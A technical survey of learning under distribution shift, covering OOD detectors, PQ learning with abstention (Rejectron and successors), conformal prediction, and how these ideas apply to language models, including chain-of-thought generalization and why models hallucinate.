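### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores or larger networks cannot fix the usual detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because low confidence and unusual features are different from unfamiliarity. A classifier can give a confident label to an object of a kind it was never trained on, and it can have low confidence on an ordinary image that fits two familiar classes, such as a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. Confidence-based methods distinguished ImageNet photographs that people had given several labels from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

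In a test of 14 image classifiers, including recent architectures, ImageNet served as the familiar data. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average. These scores did not separate striped textures from familiar images. A language model that judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence followed from another also accepted more than 92% of inputs from a different task involving questions and answers.

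It also accepted more than 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, but that result is harder to interpret. SNLI poses the same task with sentences from another source, so the model's labels may be right and its confidence justified. A detector of distribution shift should flag those pairs, while a classifier that is unsure only where it is likely to be wrong should not. Li and colleagues distinguish these goals and recommend choosing between them. Their objection is strongest for unfamiliar classes, where no available label is correct, so high confidence is always a mistake.

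To find out how much a better score could achieve, they trained a simple classifier on labelled features of both familiar and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has. Even this classifier could not tell some of the familiar and OOD images apart. With the largest network they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, overlapping features still caused an error of more than 5% on a hard set of images from classes outside ImageNet. Larger models reduced this error, but slowly.

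A more immediate obstacle is that nobody knows in advance which features will help detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular OOD set, the AUROC of the distance-based score rose by more than ten percentage points on average, but the same directions made detection worse on other sets. Combining confidence and distance helped for only some models and test sets.

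Broad pretraining is the most generally useful measure Li and colleagues tested, because it teaches a network distinctions that its final task does not require. A network that learned to tell dogs from cats during pretraining is less likely to merge them when its final task is to recognise only cats, aeroplanes and trucks. An extra class also works well when its training examples represent the unfamiliar inputs that will occur in use. Li and colleagues doubt that developers can usually collect such examples, and cite autonomous driving, where each unfamiliar situation may differ from the last.

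## Can a model that may abstain give guarantees on any test data?

Developers can rarely collect unfamiliar inputs in advance, but unlabelled inputs arrive once a model is in use. For example, a hospital could run a batch of its own scans through a diagnostic model before anyone relies on the answers. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved that with such a batch and the option to abstain, a model can have a guarantee for any test distribution, even one whose inputs all lie outside the support of the training distribution. They call this setting *PQ learning*.

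### Few errors on Q, few rejections on P

The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from the training distribution $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from the distribution in use, $Q$, which can be any distribution at all. Some rule $f$ in a hypothesis class of VC dimension $d$ gives the true label of every input. The learner returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it will answer, and it rejects everything outside $S$. Two rates measure its performance:

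$$\text{rej}_P = \Pr_{x\sim P}[x \notin S], \qquad \text{err}_Q = \Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x) \text{ and } x\in S]$$

A PQ learner must make $\text{rej}_P + \text{err}_Q$ at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $P$, every $Q$ and every $f$ in the class, once $n$ is large enough.

The guarantee counts errors on $Q$ but rejections on $P$, because no learner can promise few rejections on $Q$. If every training photo had a red corner and every photo in use has a yellow one, rejecting all the photos in use may be the only safe choice. Rejections still need some limit, since a learner could otherwise reject everything and never err. Limiting them on $P$ means the learner must answer on nearly all inputs like those in training.

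The limit on $P$ also restricts rejections on $Q$, to the extent that the two distributions overlap:

$$\text{rej}_Q \le \text{rej}_P + |P-Q|_{TV}$$

The last term is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with separate supports. An unusual scanner produces 0.1% of scans at the first hospital and 30% at the second, so the distance between the two hospitals' distributions is 29.9%. A learner that rejects 1% of the first hospital's scans therefore rejects at most 30.9% of the second's. Ordinary scans are about 0.7 times as common at the second hospital, so rejected ordinary scans make up at most about 0.7% of its total.

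### Intervals on a line

Abstention is necessary because the training data may contain almost no information. If $P$ always produces the same input, the learner gets only that input's label, and a classifier that must always answer can be wrong on almost any other input.

A simple class shows why the learner also needs unlabelled test inputs. Suppose each hypothesis returns +1 inside some interval and −1 elsewhere, and the training sample has 1,000 inputs spread uniformly over [0, 1], all labelled −1. The true interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. Every input outside the sample is therefore in the disagreement region, where consistent hypotheses give different labels. A learner that rejects this whole region will reject almost every new input, even if $Q$ is the same as $P$. Kalai and Kanade (2021) warn of this problem in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction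 with OOD test examples*. Answering −1 everywhere also fails, because an adversary who knows the true interval can choose all the test inputs from it.

If the learner sees all 1,000 test inputs, it can abstain in any gap that contains more than 20 of them and answer −1 everywhere else. The true interval lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most 20 errors, or 2%. If the test inputs come from $P$, the chance that any gap contains more than 20 is below 0.1%, so the learner almost certainly never abstains. If an adversary puts 500 test inputs in one gap, the learner abstains on all 500.

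The same attack defeats every method that fixes its rejection rule before seeing the test inputs. If the method accepts even one input that it labels wrongly, an adversary can find that input and repeat it. Something similar can happen without an adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans taken after COVID-19 arrived, which might look normal individually but suspicious as a group.

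### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension:

1. Fit a classifier $h$ to the labelled examples by ERM. Its training error is zero, because the class contains the true rule.
2. Among the rules that agree with $h$ on every training input, find the rule $c$ that disagrees with $h$ on the most test inputs that are still accepted.
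3. If $c$ disagrees with $h$ on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test set, reject all inputs on which the two differ, including future ones, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer with $h$ on everything that remains.

The second step also uses ERM, on an artificial dataset. This dataset contains $n+1$ copies of each training input with the label that $h$ gives it, and one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite label. Disagreeing with $h$ on a single training input adds $n+1$ errors, while disagreeing on all the accepted test inputs removes at most $n$. The rule with the fewest errors therefore agrees with $h$ on every training input and disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.

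Both $h$ and $c$ are consistent hypotheses, so Rejectron rejects only inputs in the disagreement region. It does not reject all of that region, because it ignores rules that differ from $h$ on few test inputs. Suppose the class contains "cat" and "cat XOR yellow corner", and $h$ is the first rule. If all test photos have yellow corners, the two rules disagree on every photo, and Rejectron rejects them all in the first round. If only 1% have yellow corners and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, it accepts those photos and risks an error rate of 1%.

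Rejectron limits errors on the test set because the true rule is one of the candidates in the second step. If $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs that Rejectron accepts, the true rule would disagree with $h$ on all of those errors, so Rejectron could not stop.

Rejections on $P$ are limited because Rejectron never rejects a training input. Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test set, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, and at most $1/\varepsilon + 1$ rules determine the accepted region. Such regions are simple enough for uniform convergence to apply, so one that contains the whole training sample also contains all but about $d/(n\varepsilon)$ of the probability under $P$, up to a logarithmic factor. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means fewer errors but more rejections, and the two balance when $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$.

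### How much data it takes

The full theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on $Q$ is at most $2\varepsilon^*$ and the rejection rate on $P$ at most $\varepsilon^*$, where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

For a class of VC dimension 10, with 100,000 labelled examples, 100,000 unlabelled inputs and 95% confidence, this guarantee allows errors on up to 20% of test inputs and rejection of up to 10% of ordinary inputs. With ten million labelled examples and ten million unlabelled inputs, these limits fall to 2.3% and 1.2%. A similar guarantee holds when an adversary who knows $P$, $f$, $h$ and the algorithm chooses each test input separately.

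Halving the tolerance takes about four times as much data, whereas under the classic bound for $P = Q$ it takes about twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this in general. They construct classes and pairs of distributions for which every learner's expected errors and rejections add up to at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, however many unlabelled inputs it has.

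Noisy labels weaken the guarantee further. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of up to $\eta$ on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on $Q$ and its rejection rate on $P$ are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. With $\eta = 2\%$ this limit is 5%, and more data do not lower it. Rejectron comes close to the limit if it penalises disagreements on training inputs less than the noiseless version does.

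### Tests on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified method on eight lower-case letters, with 7,000 training images of each. They trained one classifier to recognise the letters and another to tell training images from test images, then rejected the images that the second classifier marked as clearly test data. This is a single round of URejectron, a variant that needs no labels to decide what to reject. Full URejectron looks for two rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. It works with more than two classes but may reject inputs unnecessarily.

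Half of each test set was ordinary lower-case letters. In one set, the rest were capitals. In the other, the rest came from an adversary who had found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, changing a single pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. Goldwasser and colleagues report that, with a suitable threshold, the method made few errors on either test set and rejected few ordinary letters. They show the trade-off between errors and rejections only as curves. For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in option to reject, which sets its rejection rule without seeing test inputs. The table gives its results in per cent.

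| Test images | Rejected | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.1 | 0.02 |
| Half capitals | 45.9 | 0.8 |
| Half repeated mistakes | 24.0 | 76.8 |

SelectiveNet did well on the capitals but failed on the repeated mistakes. The 76.8% figure probably applies only to the repeated images, because the other half of that test set is ordinary letters, on which SelectiveNet almost never erred.

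These experiments do not show that Rejectron itself is practical. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) lists three obstacles: Rejectron handles only two classes, its artificial datasets grow with the square of the training sample size, and it does not control overfitting. A large neural network can fit the training labels and still flip its answer on almost any new input, so it can "disagree" even on test inputs from $P$.

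Ginsberg and colleagues therefore compare two rates of disagreement. They train one set of networks to agree with the deployed model on its training data but disagree with it on the new inputs, and another set to disagree with it on fresh inputs from the training distribution. Their test, the Detectron, signals a harmful shift if disagreement is much easier to achieve on the new inputs. They give each new input a weight of $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of new inputs, instead of copying training examples. All the disagreements together then count for less than one training example. They report better detection than earlier methods, particularly with very few test inputs, in some cases only ten. But the Detectron tests whether the distribution has changed and does not provide Rejectron's limit on errors.

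### A fixed price for abstaining

A clinic that sends rejected scans to a radiologist pays for each one, so it may care about total cost more than about separate limits on errors and rejections. Kalai and Kanade charge 1 for an error and a smaller amount $\alpha$ for abstaining, a scheme that goes back to Chow's early work on rejection. For each test input $x_i$, their method chooses a probability $a_i$ of abstaining. It minimises the highest cost that any consistent hypothesis $g$ in the set $V$ could imply:

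$$\min_{a}\ \max_{g\in V}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big(a_i\,\alpha + (1-a_i)\,\mathbf 1[g(x_i)\neq h(x_i)]\Big)$$

The learner can compute every term, because $V$ depends only on the training data and the learner has the test inputs. The true rule belongs to $V$, so the actual cost cannot exceed this maximum. In the interval example with $Q = P$, each consistent rule differs from "always −1" on the test inputs in only one gap. The fullest gap holds about ten of the 1,000 test inputs, so the cost of answering everywhere is about 1% at worst. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the cost of rejecting the whole disagreement region would be 10%.

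The expected cost per test input is at most

$$\alpha\,|P-Q|_{TV} + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

The second term shrinks roughly as $d/n$, as in learning without a shift. The lower bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ does not apply, because the learner no longer has to limit rejections on $P$ separately. For the second hospital, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the bound is 3.4%, most of which comes from abstaining on scans from the unusual scanner.

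With more data, the learner may be able to answer on those scans too. Kalai and Kanade also prove a bound that replaces the total variation distance with the amount by which $Q$ exceeds $k$ times $P$, and multiplies the second term by $k$. No scan is more than 300 times as common at the second hospital as at the first, so with $k = 300$ the first term is zero. With ten million examples, this bound is 1.5%, while the simpler one is 3.0%.

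### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron's calls to ERM can require a great deal of computation. It is easy to fit a linear rule, or *halfspace*, to data that some halfspace labels perfectly. But Rejectron's artificial datasets contain reversed labels, so there may be no halfspace that fits them perfectly, and finding the halfspace with the fewest errors on such data is intractable in general.

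In 2024, Klivans and co-authors proposed a less demanding task, *testable learning with distribution shift* (TDS). A TDS learner also receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, but it accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must label every input and have an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on $Q$. If $Q$ equals $P$, the learner must accept with high probability. Fast algorithms exist for halfspaces and several other classes. These algorithms need the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, but they work for any distribution of test inputs.

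Rejecting everything is a crude response to a small shift. Earlier TDS learners compared averages of polynomials on the training and test inputs. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) observe in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that such learners could reject a whole test set even when the total variation distance between the training and test distributions was far below $\varepsilon$. The paper's learners tolerate a distance of order $\varepsilon$. These learners look for a polynomial whose square is much larger on average on the test inputs than under the training distribution, then remove the region where the square is largest, since nearly all the test inputs there must come from outside the training distribution. Removing such regions repeatedly also gives the first PQ learners for Gaussian training inputs whose running time is polynomial in the dimension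 for any fixed tolerance.

Without an assumption about the training inputs, rejecting whole test sets is no easier than rejecting single inputs. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove this by turning any TDS learner into a PQ learner with only a polynomial increase in running time. Conversely, a PQ learner becomes a TDS learner simply by rejecting the whole test set whenever it would reject more than a small share of it.

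If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier can answer on every input. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between $m$ inputs from $P$ and $m$ from $Q$. If we replace the inputs from $P$ with inputs from $Q$ one at a time, at least one replacement must change the probability of acceptance by at least a constant divided by $m$. That step gives a weak test of whether a single input came from $P$ or $Q$. Klivans and colleagues use many such tests to sort inputs into regions, then run the TDS learner again inside each region. They reject regions that contain mostly test inputs, use the learner's classifier in regions where the learner accepts, and give an arbitrary answer in regions that test inputs almost never reach.

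The equivalence also means that hardness results for PQ learning apply to TDS learning. For halfspaces with arbitrary training distributions, TDS learning is at least as hard as learning an intersection of about $1/\varepsilon$ halfspaces, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an intersection of even two. The difficulty is computational, because a moderate number of examples is enough for a learner with unlimited time, by Rejectron's bound.

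### Asking for labels

Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the learner query the label of any input before it receives the test set. Suppose the unknown rule returns the sign of $w\cdot x$, where $w$ has length 1. The learner draws random points from a Gaussian distribution, queries their labels, multiplies each point by its label and averages the results. With suitable scaling, the average $\hat w$ is close to $w$. If the two are within $\gamma/3$ of each other, the learner can answer safely on every input $x$ of length 1 with $|\hat w\cdot x|\ge 2\gamma/3$, because the error in $\hat w$ changes the dot product by at most $\gamma/3$, which is too little to change its sign.

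Many inputs may lie closer to the boundary than that. The learner therefore applies a linear transformation that moves a reasonable share of the remaining training inputs away from the boundary, and repeats the procedure. In 100 dimensions, at most 0.5% of the training sample is left without an answer after about 2,100 rounds. The total running time is polynomial, and with high probability every answer the learner gives is right, whatever the test distribution.

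The queries can fall outside the support of the training distribution, where ERM has no information, but there must be a way to answer them. A simulator can compute the outcome for any setting of its parameters, whereas a radiologist cannot say whether random pixels show a tumour.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

An error can do more damage when a model makes a series of decisions, because each action affects what the model faces next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this setting. The learner has recordings of an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only of the same expert's situations in a new one. For a self-driving car, these could be full driving data from one city and dashcam footage from another. The learner must stop rarely in the training environment, and in the new one it must perform about as well as the expert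 until it stops.

Running Rejectron separately at each step would multiply the number of recordings needed by the square of the number of steps, or by a million for a task of 1,000 steps. Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, instead picks one *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) that matches the expert throughout the training recordings, and a few others that also do. It follows the first policy until any of the others would choose a different action, then stops.

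A few comparison policies are enough because policies drawn independently from the same distribution are equally likely to be the first to disagree. If we draw $K+1$ of them, the chance that a particular one disagrees strictly before all the others is at most $1/(K+1)$. With 99 comparison policies, the chance that one more would have triggered an earlier stop is at most 1%. A minimax argument extends this from random policies to every policy that fits the recordings, including the expert's own.

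For a finite class $\Pi$ of deterministic policies, the stopping rate and the excess cost both shrink roughly as $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, with no separate penalty for the length of the task. If policies choose actions at random, learners that pick a policy from the class need at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ labelled recordings, even for a single decision. The guarantee also assumes that stopping is safe, as it is for a car that can pull over, which is possible on most roads. Goel and colleagues also analyse handing control back to the expert, which requires the learner to leave the car in a position from which the expert can recover.

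### The true rule must stay the same

PQ learning allows any change in the inputs but assumes that the correct label for a given input stays the same. If the second hospital counts smaller abnormalities as positive, the same scan can have different correct labels at the two hospitals. Rejectron cannot detect this from unlabelled scans, so it may accept all of them and mislabel many.

The true rule also has to lie in or near the hypothesis class. Suppose it is "cat XOR yellow corner" and every rule in the class ignores the corner. A yellow corner then can't make the rules disagree, so it doesn't cause Rejectron to reject these photos, and Rejectron labels every one wrongly. A class large enough to include the true rule would also include more rules that disagree with $h$, which means more rejections and a weaker bound. The bound is vacuous for a neural network whose VC dimension exceeds the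 number of examples.

If no rule in the class is perfect, the usual guarantee for TDS learners is an error rate on $Q$ of at most $\lambda + \text{opt} + \varepsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the joint error from the domain adaptation bound and opt is the lowest error rate in the class on $P$. This bound is weak even when $P$ and $Q$ are the same. If the best rule errs on 5% of inputs, $\lambda$ is 10% because it adds the rule's error rates on $P$ and $Q$, so the bound is 15% plus $\varepsilon$, although ordinary learning would approach 5%.

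Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the term opt by changing what the learner minimises. The *shift multiaccuracy error* of a classifier $h$ is

$$\text{SMAE}(h) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x)] - \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[y\neq f(x)]\Big)$$

If the multiaccuracy error, $\text{SMAE}(h)$, is small, $h$ disagrees with each rule on the test inputs only slightly more often than that rule errs in training. The error rate of $h$ on $Q$ is at most its rate of disagreement there with the rule that has the lowest joint error, $\lambda$, plus that rule's own error rate on $Q$. This sum is at most $\text{SMAE}(h) + \lambda$. In the example, the bound falls from 15% to 10% plus the multiaccuracy error.

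The learner can estimate the multiaccuracy error from labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, and reject the test set if it cannot make this error small. It cannot estimate $\lambda$, and no method can remove that term in general. A small multiaccuracy error is therefore no evidence that the test labels follow the same rule as the training labels.

Abstaining can also be unfair. If the training data contain few members of some group, a PQ learner may reject that group's inputs far more often than others'. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues advise collecting more representative data instead.

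### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and co-authors developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In a common version, the user sets aside 999 labelled examples and gives each a score for how badly its true label fits the model's prediction. For a new input, the method returns every label whose score is no higher than the 950th lowest of the 999 scores. If the new example and the 999 are *exchangeable*, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely, the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the set contains the true label with probability at least 95%.

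This argument needs no hypothesis class and works even for a badly trained model, whereas PQ learning needs the true rule to be in or near the class. But it fails if the new input comes from a different distribution. Suppose the sets contain the right label for 95% of scans at the first hospital but for none of the scans from the unusual scanner. They would then contain the right label for only about 67% of scans at the second hospital.

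If only the input distribution shifts, importance weighting of the held-out scores can correct for it. Users usually have to estimate the weights and, as in training, $P$ must be able to produce every input that $Q$ can. Weighting red-corner photos therefore cannot guarantee coverage for photos with yellow corners.

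## Does the argument apply to language models?

The argument applies to language models because their training also minimises an average loss over a finite sample, and that sample leaves some answers undetermined. But they train on a large share of the public web, so few questions seem likely to differ from their training data as much as a yellow-corner photo differs from a training set with only red corners.

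### Next-token training

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Developers first train it on a corpus of documents by minimising

$$\hat R(\theta) = -\frac1M\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\big(x_{i,t}\mid x_{i,1},\dots,x_{i,t-1}\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of document $i$, and $M$ is the total number of tokens. This is ERM with cross-entropy loss. The input is the text so far, and the label is the next token. Two models that give the same probabilities after every context in the corpus have the same loss, whatever they output after any other prompt.

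Text differs from labelled photographs in two ways that matter here. First, tokens in the same document depend on one another, so a corpus contains far fewer independent examples than tokens. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) therefore counts each complete sequence as one example. Second, a model in use takes its own output as input. Every training context consists of real text, but after a mistake the model has to continue from text that may never have been written before.

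Many developers then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates answers and training raises their average score. This average also covers only a finite set of prompts.

### How much of prompt space does the web cover?

The argument may apply less to language models because a corpus of trillions of tokens includes most of the topics, languages and formats that appear in users' prompts. A correlation that holds throughout a small dataset, such as camels always standing on sand, will usually have exceptions somewhere on the web.

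A training corpus can contain only a tiny fraction of the plausible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only 10 tokens are plausible at each position, there are still $10^{20}$ plausible prompts, five million times the number of positions in a corpus of 20 trillion tokens. The gap is wider for longer prompts.

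Counting shows that most plausible prompts are absent from the corpus, but not that their answers are undetermined. Two labelled points can determine a threshold rule's answer a million units away, and a language model may likewise have learned rules that determine the answers to most new prompts. Most of these prompts are also within the support, because people can post almost any short text on the web, but they are in unsampled regions so improbable that no realistic corpus would contain most of them. Questions about events after the corpus was completed are a clearer example of inputs outside the support.

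Recent evidence for the optimistic side comes from Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They studied models with billions of parameters, for which bounds based on VC dimension are useless. Their bound depends instead on the number of bits $C$ needed to describe how fine-tuning changed the weights. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the researchers sample many answers to each of $m$ training prompts, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average score on new prompts is below the training average by at most about

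$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, a 100-bit change gives a margin of 6.4 percentage points. A change made up of a million 16-bit numbers gives no guarantee. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a large update by reinforcement learning, then trained a much smaller one to imitate it. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and 9–51% above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. The success of such small updates suggests that pretraining had already supplied most of what these tasks required.

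The guarantee covers new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. To extend it to any other distribution, Zhu and colleagues need labelled examples from that distribution. A thousand examples give a margin of about 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, but this tests the model in the new setting rather than predicting its performance there. The earlier results with new sentence templates showed that even a moderate change to the prompts can lower a language model's accuracy.

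### From five digits to six

Arithmetic is a useful test of coverage because the correct rule is known and the supply of problems is unlimited. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers and 810 billion of six-digit numbers. If training stops at five digits, longer problems lie outside the support of the training distribution. A model trained on five-digit addition may fit its training data perfectly and still fail on six digits, which Yang and colleagues note often happens in practice. The rules "add the two numbers" and "add the last five digits of each" agree on every five-digit problem but differ on longer ones.

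For some simple model classes, theory gives a length such that the correct answers for all inputs up to that length determine the answers for all longer inputs. Yang and colleagues review results for C-RASP, a programming language whose programs can be converted into transformers. For a restricted version that corresponds to one-layer transformers, the required length grows at most as the square of the numerical precision. For the full language, no computable function of a program's size bounds the required length. These results assume correct labels for every string up to that length, which no web corpus provides.

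A model can also break a long problem into short steps and write them down, a method called *chain-of-thought* reasoning. Liang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. Each problem consisted of a string of symbols and a list of operations to apply in order, such as reversing the string or removing duplicates. Each training set contained one-step problems, three-step problems, or a mixture of three-step and five-step problems, with about 5,000 steps in total. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 new problems of each length, averaged over three seeds.

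| Training problems | Writes out steps? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 steps | yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 and 5 steps | yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 1 step | no | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 steps | no | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 steps | no | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

Models trained on three-step problems solved 79% of nine-step problems when they wrote out the steps and 5% when they didn't. Models could also combine an operation with others after practising it only on its own. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still 87% when no multi-step training problem included reversal.

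### When do the steps carry over?

Liang and colleagues explain this success with a theorem. Their model repeatedly applies a single predictor to a *state*, the text that records where the calculation has got to. Each of $T$ steps adds $k$ tokens. Let $R_i$ be the predictor's average loss at step $i$ when it starts from a correct state, and let $B$ be the largest possible loss per token. The risk on the whole task is then at most

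$$\frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

The proof is based on the first mistake in the chain. Until then, every state is correct, so $R_i$ measures the predictor's performance on those states. If the model picks a wrong token, it gave the right one a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token, one of the step's $k$, is at least $\log 2$. The probability of a wrong step is therefore at most $kR_i/\log 2$. With nine steps of five tokens and an average loss of 0.001 per token, the chance of any mistake is at most 6.5%.

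So the whole problem can be new as long as the steps are familiar. A model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German by way of French, even if the training data contain no English–German pairs. Because every step uses the same predictor, the part of the bound that comes from limited data grows only as $\sqrt{T/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples for each step.

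The theorem assumes that the model learned the steps on the distribution of states it will meet in the long problem. If it did not, the bound gains a term for each step,

$$\sup_{f}\big|R_{D_i}(f) - R_{Q_i}(f)\big|$$

where $D_i$ and $Q_i$ are the distributions of step $i$ in the target task and in training, and $f$ ranges over all the models in the class. Like the divergence in the domain adaptation bound, this term can be so large that the guarantee is useless. Missing data then cause the same problem for single steps as they did for whole tasks.

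The experiment probably violates the assumption, because each state lists the operations still to come, so a nine-step problem starts with a longer list than any in training. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, 99.3% accuracy on three steps would imply about 98% on nine, but measured accuracy was 79%. For the model trained on single steps, the same calculation gives 77%, but measured accuracy was 22%. Steps evidently became harder in longer problems. Removing the list of remaining operations and the current string from the written steps lowered average accuracy on seven steps from 85% to 68%, because the model then lacked information it needed.

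The theory also requires training data that shows the intermediate steps. It does not cover models that learn their reasoning by reinforcement learning or search among several chains, as many current reasoning models do.

### Facts that appear once

Nobody can infer a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses such facts to explain why language models produce plausible falsehoods, known as *hallucinations*. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, describes a chatbot that confidently gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong.

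The analysis turns text generation into a classification problem. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible but wrong ones. A classifier has to tell them apart on a test where half the examples come from the training distribution $p$, which the analysis assumes to be free of errors, and half are random members of $E$. Any language model $\hat p$ can serve as the classifier by accepting the texts to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. If this classifier's error rate is $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$, the probability that the model generates an error satisfies

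$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the probabilities that $\hat p$ and $p$ give to the set of accepted texts.

The proof adds up the classifier's two types of mistake. Every wrong text it accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so the share of $E$ that it accepts is at most the model's probability of generating an accepted wrong text. The share of valid text it rejects is at most the model's probability of generating any rejected text, plus $\delta$. Rejected valid texts contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to that probability, and rejected wrong texts contribute the rest. The two shares add up to $2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}$, which gives the bound.

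Next-token training tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the model gave the accepted texts the wrong total probability, rescaling their probabilities would reduce its cross-entropy loss. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large $\delta$ and fits the corpus badly.

Learning birthdays is like learning with the class that contains every labelling, but with 365 possible labels instead of two. The training data do not constrain the birthday of anyone who isn't in them. To estimate how often this matters, Kalai and colleagues use the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Alan Turing devised this share as an estimate of the total probability of everything a sample has missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally probable regions and 1,000 examples, about 37% of the examples are alone in their region, and the missed regions hold about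 37% of the probability.

If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the corpus, a model that has only been pretrained should answer at least roughly 20% of birthday questions incorrectly. The exact theorem lowers this bound by $\delta$, by a small term that depends on the number of possible answers, and by $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. With $\delta = 0$, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for a million. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) introduced an earlier form of the result, which did not include prompts or the option to abstain.

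The theorem concerns questions from the training distribution, so it describes errors on questions that the distribution could produce but the training sample lacks. Kalai and colleagues list unusual prompts as another cause of error but prove no bound for them. Some errors are not caused by missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly by spelling the word out.

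### Scoring that makes guessing costly

Hallucinations are avoidable in principle, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage models from declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

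They propose a penalty for errors, stated in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so answering pays. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the model should abstain.

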